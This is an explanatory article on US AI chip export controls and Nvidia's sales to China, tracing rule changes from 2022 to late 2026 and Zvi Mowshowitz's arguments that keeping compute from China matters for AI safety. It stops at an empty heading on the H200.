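# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI chip export controls and Nvidia's sales to China

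## What are the AI chip export controls, and how have they changed?

The AI chip export controls are United States rules that forbid, or require a government licence for, sales of the most capable AI processors to certain countries and buyers. China is the main target. The rules date from October 2022, and two administrations have revised them many times since. They concern compute, the processing power used to train AI models and to run them once trained (inference). Both jobs take very large numbers of specialised chips working together. The best-known chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

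Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter on AI news and policy. He considers losing human control of advanced AI a real danger. Since 2025 he has repeatedly argued that the United States should keep its most capable chips out of China, and he has opposed most moves to loosen the export controls.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the chip export controls. It sets a performance threshold, and a company must apply for a licence to sell a chip above that threshold to a Chinese buyer. BIS reviews each application under a stated policy, which for the strongest chips was long a presumption of denial. The government can therefore loosen the controls by granting more licences without changing the threshold, and that is mostly how it has loosened them since 2025. The rules also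 cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so they apply to chips shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to China.

In October 2022 BIS based its export controls on the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the effect as a ban on any AI chip equal to the A100 or better. BIS used two measures to define "equal". The first was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. The second, now called total processing performance (TPP), was the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS set the TPP threshold at 4,800, just below the A100's score of 4,992 (312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers).

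A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 to sell in China. These were versions of its leading chips with the same processing power but slower connections to other chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed threshold, so 4,800 TPP alone was enough to require a licence. To catch smaller processors, it also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Almost any modern data-centre chip with at least 2,400 TPP is dense enough to need a licence, while between 1,600 and 2,400 TPP only the densest chips need one.

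Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that it does 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That comes to 2,368 TPP, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to design chips under the threshold, because it could sell them in China without a licence. According to McGuire, China supplied 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Nvidia also had reason to keep memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves on and off the chip) high, because TPP does not count it. The H20 has a fraction of the processing power of Nvidia's full-strength chips, but its memory bandwidth is close to theirs. This made it a poor chip for training, which needs a great deal of both, but a rather good one for inference, which often depends more on bandwidth.

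### The chips in dispute

Since 2025 the argument has mostly been about three Nvidia chips: the H20, the H200 and the B30A. The H20 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, while Nvidia planned the B30A as a China-only chip in the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's flagship was the B300 when the government made its decision on the H200 in December 2025.

| Chip | Generation | Processing power (TPP) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
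|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, weakened for China | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Hopper, full strength | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
| B30A | Blackwell, half-size | about 30,000 | 4.0 |
| B300 | Blackwell, flagship | about 60,000 | 8.0 |

The B30A figures describe a product that Nvidia never launched. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* reported that it would have a single compute die and about half the performance and memory of a B300. On that basis, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimated its performance at more than 12 times that of the H20. IFP is a Washington think tank that, like McGuire, favours strict controls.

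The B30A, which Washington refused to let Nvidia sell to China, is only modestly better than the H200, which it approved a month later. The TPP column makes the B30A look about twice as good because TPP records a chip's best score, and Blackwell chips like the B30A get theirs from 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips like the H200 cannot do natively. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) judged that most AI training probably did not yet use 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits the B30A would be only about a quarter faster than the H200, and the H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth. Performance per dollar matters more than either number, since buyers can link more chips together. IFP estimated that a Chinese lab building a training cluster from H200s would pay about 50 percent more than an American lab would pay for the same performance from B300s. With B30As it would pay about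 20 percent more.

### The diffusion rule

Controls aimed only at China can fail because a buyer in another country may resell chips to a Chinese company or rent it access to them. Either counts as diversion if the company is not allowed to have the chips or access it gets. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule meant to address this, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three tiers.

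The first tier was the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, where buyers faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the last tier and could expect to get no chips. Most of the world was in the middle tier, including India, Poland and the Gulf states. Each of these countries had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100-class chips (the H100 is a slightly older version of the H200). Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips a year did not count towards the cap. Large cloud companies could exceed it if they met security standards and kept most of their compute in the first tier. The rule also placed the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

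Companies were to start complying with the diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. Most accounts call this announcement the rescission, although the rule legally remained in place for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes lasting confusion over which parts still applied. The promised replacement did not appear. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that he did not think the rule was "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

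### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration at first tightened controls on sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory bandwidth, now needed a licence, and sales stopped. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed itself in July and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the China sales, an arrangement with little precedent in export control, where a licence normally depends on security. The same month, President Trump said he was considering a Blackwell chip for China with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent, which TrendForce linked to the B30A. Meanwhile, the H20 deal was having little effect. IFP reports that Chinese regulators blocked imports of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic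 alternatives.

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea at the end of October 2025. He said afterwards that they had discussed chip purchases, though not Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell products. In November his administration decided against exporting the B30A. On 8 December it announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip that Washington had approved for export to China, with over six times the processing power of the H20.

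Trump called the 25 percent charge a tariff, and it works as one. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects the duty on import, and then go on to China. This detour is legally convenient because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. It now reviews licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, with conditions on security and supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

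### Approval without many deliveries

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but none had received any. Reluctance at the top of BIS does not seem to have caused the delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. On 14 July Kessler testified that shipments had begun but that exports so far were "minimal". Reuters reported the same day that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms had won approval to buy advanced Nvidia or AMD chips.

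Sales picked up after that. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. For comparison, McGuire based the forecast of what H200 sales could do for Chinese AI on three million chips in 2026.

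China's behavior surprised some supporters of the controls. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win something better. China then got something better and restricted that as well. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, but Reuters gives a simpler motive, that China wants to depend less on American technology. The government has kept to that goal even as Chinese companies run short of compute.

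On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts, "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." The company's sales forecast included no such shipments. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) also reported the halt. Kress gave no reason for it and did not say whether it was permanent. Washington had not withdrawn its approval, and the stock in Hong Kong suggests that Chinese import policy was a major reason.

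### The rules of November 2026

Kress was chief executive because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had resigned the week before. Huang had come under scrutiny for his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The case involves both the diversion of chips and remote access to them, and until then the controls had dealt clearly only with the first. A Chinese company could not buy a Blackwell chip, but as McGuire described the rules in late 2025, it could rent one through the cloud.

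In mid-November BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop anyone from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries and, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described the rule as taking effect immediately, while Morrison Foerster says it took legal effect on publication, on 19 November.

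The main provision requires a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, a low threshold that about 760 H200s or 200 B300s would reach. Sites that operate as one networked whole count together, and the requirement also applies if an owner switches to serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

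A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for those going to qualifying American-owned buyers. All five countries had been in the diffusion rule's middle tier. The same document formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights, but the licence requirement restores part of its geographical reach without the national caps. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, so some of this may change. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, because the rule contains what the firm calls "contestable assertions" on that question.

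Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Its board said it had taken input from senior levels of the US government and was confident his return posed no national security risk. It had also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance. On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Huang (2026) said in his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that under questioning he conceded smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Several bills to tighten the controls are before the Senate, including one that would let Congress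 review licences for advanced chips bound for China.

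## Why does Mowshowitz think chip controls matter for AI safety?

Mowshowitz thinks AI companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If they build it before they know how to control it, he expects humanity to lose control of the future and quite possibly to die out. He values chip controls because they affect how far ahead the United States will be when the most dangerous systems arrive, though the controls do not make any AI system safer by themselves.

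### The argument in steps

He makes this case in pieces, across a year of posts from May 2025 to April 2026. Put together, it has four steps.

1. Compute limits what AI developers can do. Mowshowitz's *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* (2025) calls access to compute America's greatest advantage in AI. Chinese labs specialise in cheap models, he says, largely because they lack the compute for anything else.
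2. The supply of advanced chips is nearly fixed in the short run, and American buyers would take all of it. As he put it in *The AI Action Plan Has Good Marginal Proposals But Terrible Rhetoric* (2025), "every chip we sell is one less chip we have".
3. More chips would bring Chinese developers level, since China already has the electricity to run them. Mowshowitz's *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* (2025) warned that with enough B30As China could match American compute "in short order".
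4. A close race would be dangerous whoever won it. If China catches up, he wrote in the same post, superintelligence will be "built in extreme haste and recklessness no matter who does it". America would also be in a weaker position if the two countries needed to make a deal.

Most of the safety argument depends on the last step, which Mowshowitz says the least about. The usual reasoning is that a developer can delay a release for more testing when it has a comfortable lead, but feels that it can't when a rival is a few weeks behind. He mainly predicts that everyone would "collectively lose their minds".

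*Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025) compares the American alarm over R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to the "missile gap" scare of the Kennedy era. Mowshowitz estimated that R1 was four to six months behind the leading American models at best. A Chinese model that matched them would probably cause more alarm. But the alarm over R1 came while the controls were in force and America was ahead, so a lead does not guarantee calm.

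### Capabilities and promises

In April 2026 Mowshowitz added an argument about misuse, which applies even if nobody builds superintelligence. He was responding to an interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Jensen Huang on whether a Chinese company with a model like Mythos would threaten American security. Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic, had raised fears about cyberattacks. Huang answered that the United States and China should talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

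Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), called this naive. He argued that it is much harder to enforce a promise not to use AI for something than to make sure AI can't do it. He said China already ignores its understandings about cyberattacks. Checking a new promise would require monitoring every request to the powerful models, which he called "the bare minimum". Chinese companies also publish many of their models for anyone to download, so North Korea could use them even if Beijing kept its word. He thinks promises can work when very few parties have the capability, as with nuclear weapons, and he supports an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command.

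He is surely right that a promise about a freely available tool is hard to check. But chip controls are an imperfect alternative, because they delay a capability rather than prevent it. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the point of the controls is to gain a lead at the critical time, even one of 12 to 18 months. Wildeford adds that compute could determine whether China runs a thousand offensive AI agents or a million. A delay gives defenders time to repair their software, but some agreement may still be necessary once that time runs out.

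### Why he usually puts safety last

Mowshowitz makes the safety argument in a few paragraphs near the end of the B30A post, under the heading "Oh Yeah That Other Thing". Until then he argues entirely from the White House's own goals, which were to beat China, win market share for American models and keep a military and diplomatic edge. He explains that safety is "not what is important to the people negotiating and advising on this". He wants to show that even officials who care only about winning should refuse the sale. He spends even less of the H200 post on safety.

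In May 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that he understood the White House's choice to put the AI race ahead of human survival, but disagreed with it. He would rather have been discussing how people can keep the ability to steer the future. He also wanted investment in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, to reach the point where more safety would mean slower progress. He argued that America was spending so little on alignment that spending more would help American AI even commercially. He called keeping the chips "the very least we can do".

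That phrase is about as close as he comes to ranking chip controls among safety measures. He calls compute the most important weapon in the AI race, but that is a claim about strategy. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025), his review of a White House policy document, he warmly praised its proposals to enforce the controls and close their loopholes. He was just as pleased with its plan to test advanced models for national security risks, and he called biological threats the biggest practical near-term danger. He does not seem to have said whether controls matter more than testing or alignment research.

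### Is every exported chip a loss to America?

Mowshowitz stated his assumption about supply most carefully in a May 2025 essay on chip sales to the Gulf, carried by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. He wrote that the test is what would have happened to the exported chips without the sale. The assumption holds only if American technology companies have enough money to buy all the chips and enough electricity to run them. If either ran short, some exported chips would otherwise have gone unused.

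Huang and Patel agreed in their interview that chips were scarce, which supports the assumption for 2026. Huang also said the industry can clear any bottleneck in two or three years once it sees the demand, so the shortage may not last. Mowshowitz has suggested ways to deal with a surplus. In 2025 he said he would be happy for the US government to buy any chips the rules left unsold, and disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares. In 2026 he proposed that Nvidia meet Western demand first and only then discuss selling the rest to China.

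That compromise partly conflicts with his safety argument, because surplus chips would also help Chinese developers catch up. Suppose America has ten units of compute and China has one. If two units go to China instead of America, the ratio falls from 10:1 to about 2.7:1. If Nvidia makes two extra units for China and America loses nothing, the ratio still falls to about 3.3:1. Most of the narrowing comes from China's gain, so whether supply is fixed matters more to the economic case against exports than to the fear of a close race.

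### How short of compute is China?

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. According to Mowshowitz, DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model makes clear that more compute would have made the model far more capable and let the company serve it to users much faster. He adds that the shortage and attempts to use Huawei's chips have reportedly caused problems in DeepSeek's training runs. David Feith, a supporter of the controls, testified in June 2026 that leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent had all publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint.

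The usual estimate is that China has about a tenth of America's compute. Patel used it in his interview with Huang, and Mowshowitz endorsed it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started from the same tenfold advantage in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The figure is a round number, and Huang claimed in the interview that America had a hundred times as much compute as anywhere else. Mowshowitz also says, without giving a source, that China had about as much compute as America before the controls. The controls don't explain all of the change since then, because American companies have been spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

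China has a tenth of the compute, but its models are not proportionally worse. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. But it points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, thanks to better memory management and synthetic data (training material that AI models generate).

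Chinese developers also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which they train a smaller "student" model on answers from a strong "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to developers short of compute because they could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

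Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that it could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs elsewhere.

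Mowshowitz's safety argument is weaker if Chinese labs can stay only a few months behind by learning from American models, because America could then keep a large lead in compute and still face the close race he fears. His argument about misuse is less affected, because copied models still need chips to run, and the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

### Would controls make the race worse?

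Some of the sharpest objections come from people who also fear superintelligence. In May 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that if the government's priority was to win the race, the least it could do was try to win. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment under that post why anyone worried about AI should urge the government to try. He thought this was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation, and compared it to the joke about a condemned engineer who explains what is wrong with the guillotine. Another commenter, orthonormal, defended Mowshowitz, saying that he wants nobody to build superintelligence soon and thinks that goal also favours controls, but is writing for people who want to win. That explains why he argues as he does, but it leaves open whether a stronger American position makes cooperation less likely.

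Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the same post, was glad to see America lose chips if that slowed its AI companies down. He doubted that China had much will to race towards superintelligence unless American labs provoked it, and said he would rather have three more years than bet on American labs being more careful. He conceded that keeping chips in Western hands would make it easier to ban the research or negotiate an international ban, which is close to Mowshowitz's point about bargaining. Four months later, Mowshowitz had written none of the eight comments under the post.

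Chip controls also signal America's aims toward China. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that America's earlier policy was to stop China from building its own frontier AI, not to hold back its overall growth. A ban on the H20, a chip mainly for inference, suggests that the aim has widened. Mowshowitz opposed selling the H20.

Mowshowitz accepts a version of this worry about language. In his post on the Action Plan's rhetoric, he complained that American talk of a race pushes China to race harder. Refusing to sell China good chips is surely at least as provocative as a speech, and he doesn't seem to have explained why it wouldn't have the same effect. He replies that exports would equip China to race, but this doesn't address whether controls would make China want to race more.

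Mowshowitz does not want America to race at full speed either. "This is not me saying we should race," he wrote in April 2026, in a post where he also strongly supported talks with China on AI safety. In 2025, under the heading "Pick Up The Phone", he urged the government to prepare ways to verify a deal with China in case one became necessary. He thought the technical problems were probably solvable if people tried. He accepted that some chips are weak enough to sell to China safely, but he did not think the H20 was one of them.

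Readers have also questioned whether an American lead is any safer. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, a European reader commented on the B30A post that the United States already seemed as reckless as it could be. Another replied that China's government could coordinate far more forcefully, either to restrict training or to mobilise for superintelligence, and that chip sales would be hard to undo. Mowshowitz predicts haste "no matter who does it", whether or not China is the more reckless country, though he also lists China getting there first as a danger. He agrees that a lead is not enough. If America wins simply by going as fast as possible, he wrote, "The AIs win the future." A lead helps only if companies or the government use the extra time for safety work, and he thinks they are doing far too little.

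Other readers worry more about war. One, commenting on the B30A post, recalled that an American oil embargo helped push Japan towards war in 1941. Another, on the H200 post, argued that trade gives both countries a reason to keep the peace, and that China should benefit from TSMC's survival. A third argued in April 2026 that China has less reason to attack Taiwan if it can buy Nvidia chips made there.

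Mowshowitz does not appear to have answered the argument that China would have less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it could not buy the chips made there. He favours a broader trade deal with China, and he has written that giving up Taiwan would be the worst mistake America could make, but neither position settles whether the argument is right. The best evidence on his side is that Beijing has restricted imports of both the H20 and the H200, so access to Nvidia's chips may not be valuable enough to it to discourage a war.

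## What did he say as each restriction was loosened?

Mowshowitz usually responded to a decision within days, often in his weekly roundup of AI news. He already opposed the sales when the loosening began. In April 2025, while Washington was arguing about President Trump's tariffs, he wrote in *AI #111* that selling top AI chips to China was "the one trade we need to restrict" and complained that America was failing to restrict it.

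### The diffusion rule

Mowshowitz cared more about what the Biden diffusion rule achieved than about its wording. In early May 2025, when the Trump administration was promising something simpler, he agreed that the rule could be improved. He feared that officials would simplify it, or use it as leverage in other negotiations, until it no longer kept compute out of China. He thought Malaysia showed why America needed such a rule, and said he would be "rather surprised" if the data centres there were not largely Chinese in practice.

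The administration dropped the rule days later. Mowshowitz replied on 14 May that "something similar must take its place". He was happy for the remaining NATO countries to move into the top tier or a new tier just below it. He wanted any replacement to stop China from buying or otherwise getting access to large quantities of American chips, and said he would believe it was effective when he saw it.

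The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, also wanted to keep a tiered system, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland and more effort to stop smuggling. But it recommended using chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries, which is close to what Mowshowitz had warned against. It also worried that overly strict rules would shut American companies out of major markets. Mowshowitz thought this would do little harm, because he expected Western customers to buy every chip.

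The administration said it dropped the rule on diplomatic grounds, objecting to "downgrading" dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Mowshowitz answered that most of these countries had always had that status, and gave the example of Saudi Arabia, which was never in NATO. He added that America was doing more damage to its alliances in other ways, particularly through trade policy.

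He was right to doubt the replacement, which never came. But the remote-access rule of November 2026 singled out Malaysia and four other countries for licensing. Officials had evidently come to share his suspicion, though the rule doesn't show how many of the chips in Malaysia served Chinese users.

### The Gulf deals

The administration announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) the same week it dropped the rule. The largest project was a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, estimated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. Bloomberg reported that 80 percent of the UAE's chips would go to American companies and 20 percent to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm.

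Mowshowitz disliked the deals but did not reject them outright, partly because the government had not published the terms. In the essay that ChinaTalk carried, he said such a deal would be justifiable if all of the following were true:

- America would keep physical control of the chips and decide what happened with the compute, and could count on the two governments to stay friendly.
- This was essentially the best deal available.
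- The deal would make a real difference to how many chips America or China could put to use. That would be so if American companies would otherwise have run out of money or electricity for most of these chips, or if China had spare chips and nowhere to run them.
- The partnerships were worth more diplomatically than he could tell from public information.

Mowshowitz doubted that the deals met this demanding test. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, thought America was clearly winning, and defended the deals by citing money, alignment with America and electricity.

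SemiAnalysis expected American companies to have trouble financing so much construction. Mowshowitz called this a "major crux" and pointed out that the big technology companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could borrow cheaply. He also distrusted the sums the Gulf governments were promising. The UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in America over ten years, but its existing direct investment there was $38 billion. By August he noted that even the technology companies were running out of internal capital and starting to issue debt. This partly supports SemiAnalysis's view, although he still thought lending to the largest of them looked very safe.

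SemiAnalysis also argued that the deals would tie the Gulf states to American technology. Mowshowitz questioned which side would become dependent on the other. He compared the arrangement to a bank loan so large that the debt becomes the bank's problem, and said the Gulf governments could cut the power to the data centres whenever they liked.

He agreed that electricity was valuable, but objected that America could build its own power plants if it made permits easier to get. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom he quoted, thought local opposition would prevent America from building fast enough. Cowen guessed, with very little confidence, that he would make the deals if he were president. Much of their disagreement is about whether to treat American permitting as fixed. Mowshowitz would accept the deals only as a "second best" made necessary by America's own mistakes.

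In August Mowshowitz found a better answer to the argument for building data centres in the Gulf. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, suggested that data centres could use the grid's spare capacity if they accepted being offline 0.25 percent of the time. Ball estimated that this would free 76 gigawatts, about 15 times the size of the Abu Dhabi campus. In *AI #130* (2025), Mowshowitz said this mostly nullified the argument for the Gulf, but he worried that people would think the problem was solved and stop building new power plants.

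Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, was harsher about the deals. He argued that the Gulf states' real alternative was no chips, since Huawei could not supply them, and that America should at least have demanded an off-switch for its cloud companies. Mowshowitz said America's bargaining position might have been weaker than Schneider thought. He also wrote that if he was wrong about the Gulf, his mistake was probably about geopolitics, which was not his specialty. Discussions that week had moved him slightly towards thinking the two countries mattered more than he had realised.

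### Counting server racks

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the team that negotiated the deals. He said a security agreement would easily prevent diversion. AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, he said, so an auditor could visit a data centre and "count server racks". Mowshowitz was terrified that people were praising this statement.

Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3 model whether Sacks's words were accurate, without naming Sacks. Its answer was that they were mostly wrong. The chips slide out of a rack in minutes, and a 20-kilogram suitcase of them would be worth more than a million dollars. An auditor who counted racks would not notice that someone had swapped the chips for dummies.

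Mowshowitz then asked the model what share of its chips G42's data centre would probably lose if this was the only security. The model gave a 90 percent confidence interval of 5 to 50 percent. G42 was to have a fifth of the UAE's chips, and he generously assumed that nobody would smuggle any out of the American companies' data centres. The overall loss would then be between 1 and 10 percent. If the campus held 2.5 million B200s, that would be 25,000 to 250,000 chips.

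These figures are a chatbot's guess. Mowshowitz showed no data on diversion to support them, and the high end is ten times the low end. The chatbot's output also included the false claim that export rules already treated remote use by restricted customers as a violation. Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The point about dummy chips is good even without numbers. Schneider added in an editor's note that a former head of BIS told him in 2022 that the Commerce Department had only two people in China to inspect sites.

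Mowshowitz presumed that the real precautions would be much better than those Sacks described. He worried more about remote access than about smuggling, since a Chinese company that can log in to a data centre doesn't need to remove the chips. Counting racks would not prevent remote access. His judgement on this has held up well, because the Megaspeed investigation and the November 2026 rule both concern Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

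### The H20 and the government's share

When the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China in July 2025, Mowshowitz objected most to the production of new chips. In *The Week in AI Governance* (2025), he argued that selling China the H20s Nvidia had in stock was already bad, because Western buyers would have taken them. But Nvidia had reportedly ordered another 300,000 from TSMC, which he thought was worse because it used factory capacity that could have made chips for America.

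Mowshowitz also pointed out that the government was waiving its export controls even though Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had said the main problem was weak enforcement, not the rules themselves. He asked whether the government could stop issuing the waivers. He claimed that "the experts all agree" the H20 was too powerful to sell. Twenty national security experts had signed a letter against the sales, but others, such as Leicht, argued for them.

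In August the administration agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's chip sales to China. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #129*, accused it of "selling out our national security". But he thought two former Trump officials were exaggerating when they wrote that people might remember the decision as the moment America surrendered its technological advantage. He said the sale substantially weakened America's position, but he called the idea that it would doom the country by itself "Nvidia-level hyperbole".

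He was less restrained about the legality of the 15 percent share, which he called "blatantly unconstitutional". The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and in 1998 a unanimous Supreme Court read this as a complete ban on export taxes. Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* (2025) reported a possible way around the ban. Clark Packard, a trade researcher at the Cato Institute, noted that the clause restrains Congress, and the president was imposing this tax. But Packard also pointed out that a president who taxes without Congress has a different constitutional problem.

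It was less clear whether anyone would stop the payments. Mowshowitz thought a court might forbid them after Nvidia had its licence, but he also relayed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that perhaps nobody could sue. A Cato Institute commentary called the arrangement probably unconstitutional and doubted that a challenge would come soon. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argued that companies and states can sue over both the 15 percent share and the later 25 percent charge on the H200. The administration seems to have seen the difficulty too, which is why, according to heise online's *AI Chips for China*, it had to present the H200 charge as an import duty.

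Mowshowitz misjudged China's response to the H20. In the same August post, he noted reports that Beijing was asking companies not to use the chip, but wrote that the Chinese would have to "absolutely lose their minds" to refuse it. A week later they were turning it down. Sinocism, a newsletter about China, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick's comments about the sales had been "insulting". Mowshowitz joked that insulting the customer might work better than export controls.

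He also liked the policy researcher Janet Egan's suggestion that America could put the H20s in the cloud and rent them to Chinese companies. Although he feared remote access in the Gulf, renting would have given America more control. An American provider could cut off Chinese customers, while America might have had little power over what G42 did. Renting would still have given Chinese developers more compute, so he was accepting some of the harm in exchange for leverage.

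### The B30A

In August, Mowshowitz said that if the government allowed exports of a Blackwell chip, he would stop pretending it was trying to beat China at anything except chip sales. By late October, the B30A seemed to be up for negotiation at Trump's meeting with Xi. The day before the expected talks, he wrote that refusing to sell it was "basically the only thing" America had to do, apart from getting a reasonable deal overall. He thought the only worse concessions would be giving up Taiwan or relaxing the controls on chipmaking equipment.

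He took his numbers from IFP, which favours strict controls. He quoted its findings that the B30A had more than 12 times the H20's processing power and exceeded the export threshold by more than 18 times. IFP thought China could subsidise the extra 20 percent that a B30A cluster would cost.

IFP claimed that America could go from having 31 times as much compute as China to having slightly less, with China holding 1.1 times America's total. The first figure was a best case for America, and the second was what might happen if Washington decided to "sell the farm", as IFP's Caleb Watney put it. Neither figure is a forecast of what a limited approval would have done. Mowshowitz noted that the outcome depended on how many chips Nvidia chose to send to China, but he thought there was every reason to expect a lot.

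He also considered whether China might refuse the B30A as it had refused the H20. In August he had answered "who knows?", but now he thought it "highly unlikely". His main evidence was that Nvidia's shares had just risen 9 percent, which he attributed to the chance of sales to China. But the same post lists about ten Nvidia announcements from that Tuesday that could easily have caused the rise, including $500 billion in expected revenue and seven new supercomputers for the Department of Energy.

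His advice did not depend on the forecast, because he argued that offering chips China didn't want would win America nothing in the negotiation. The administration decided against the sale in November, so China never had to choose. China's later restrictions on the H200, which was also far more powerful than the H20, suggest that "highly unlikely" was too confident.

### The H200

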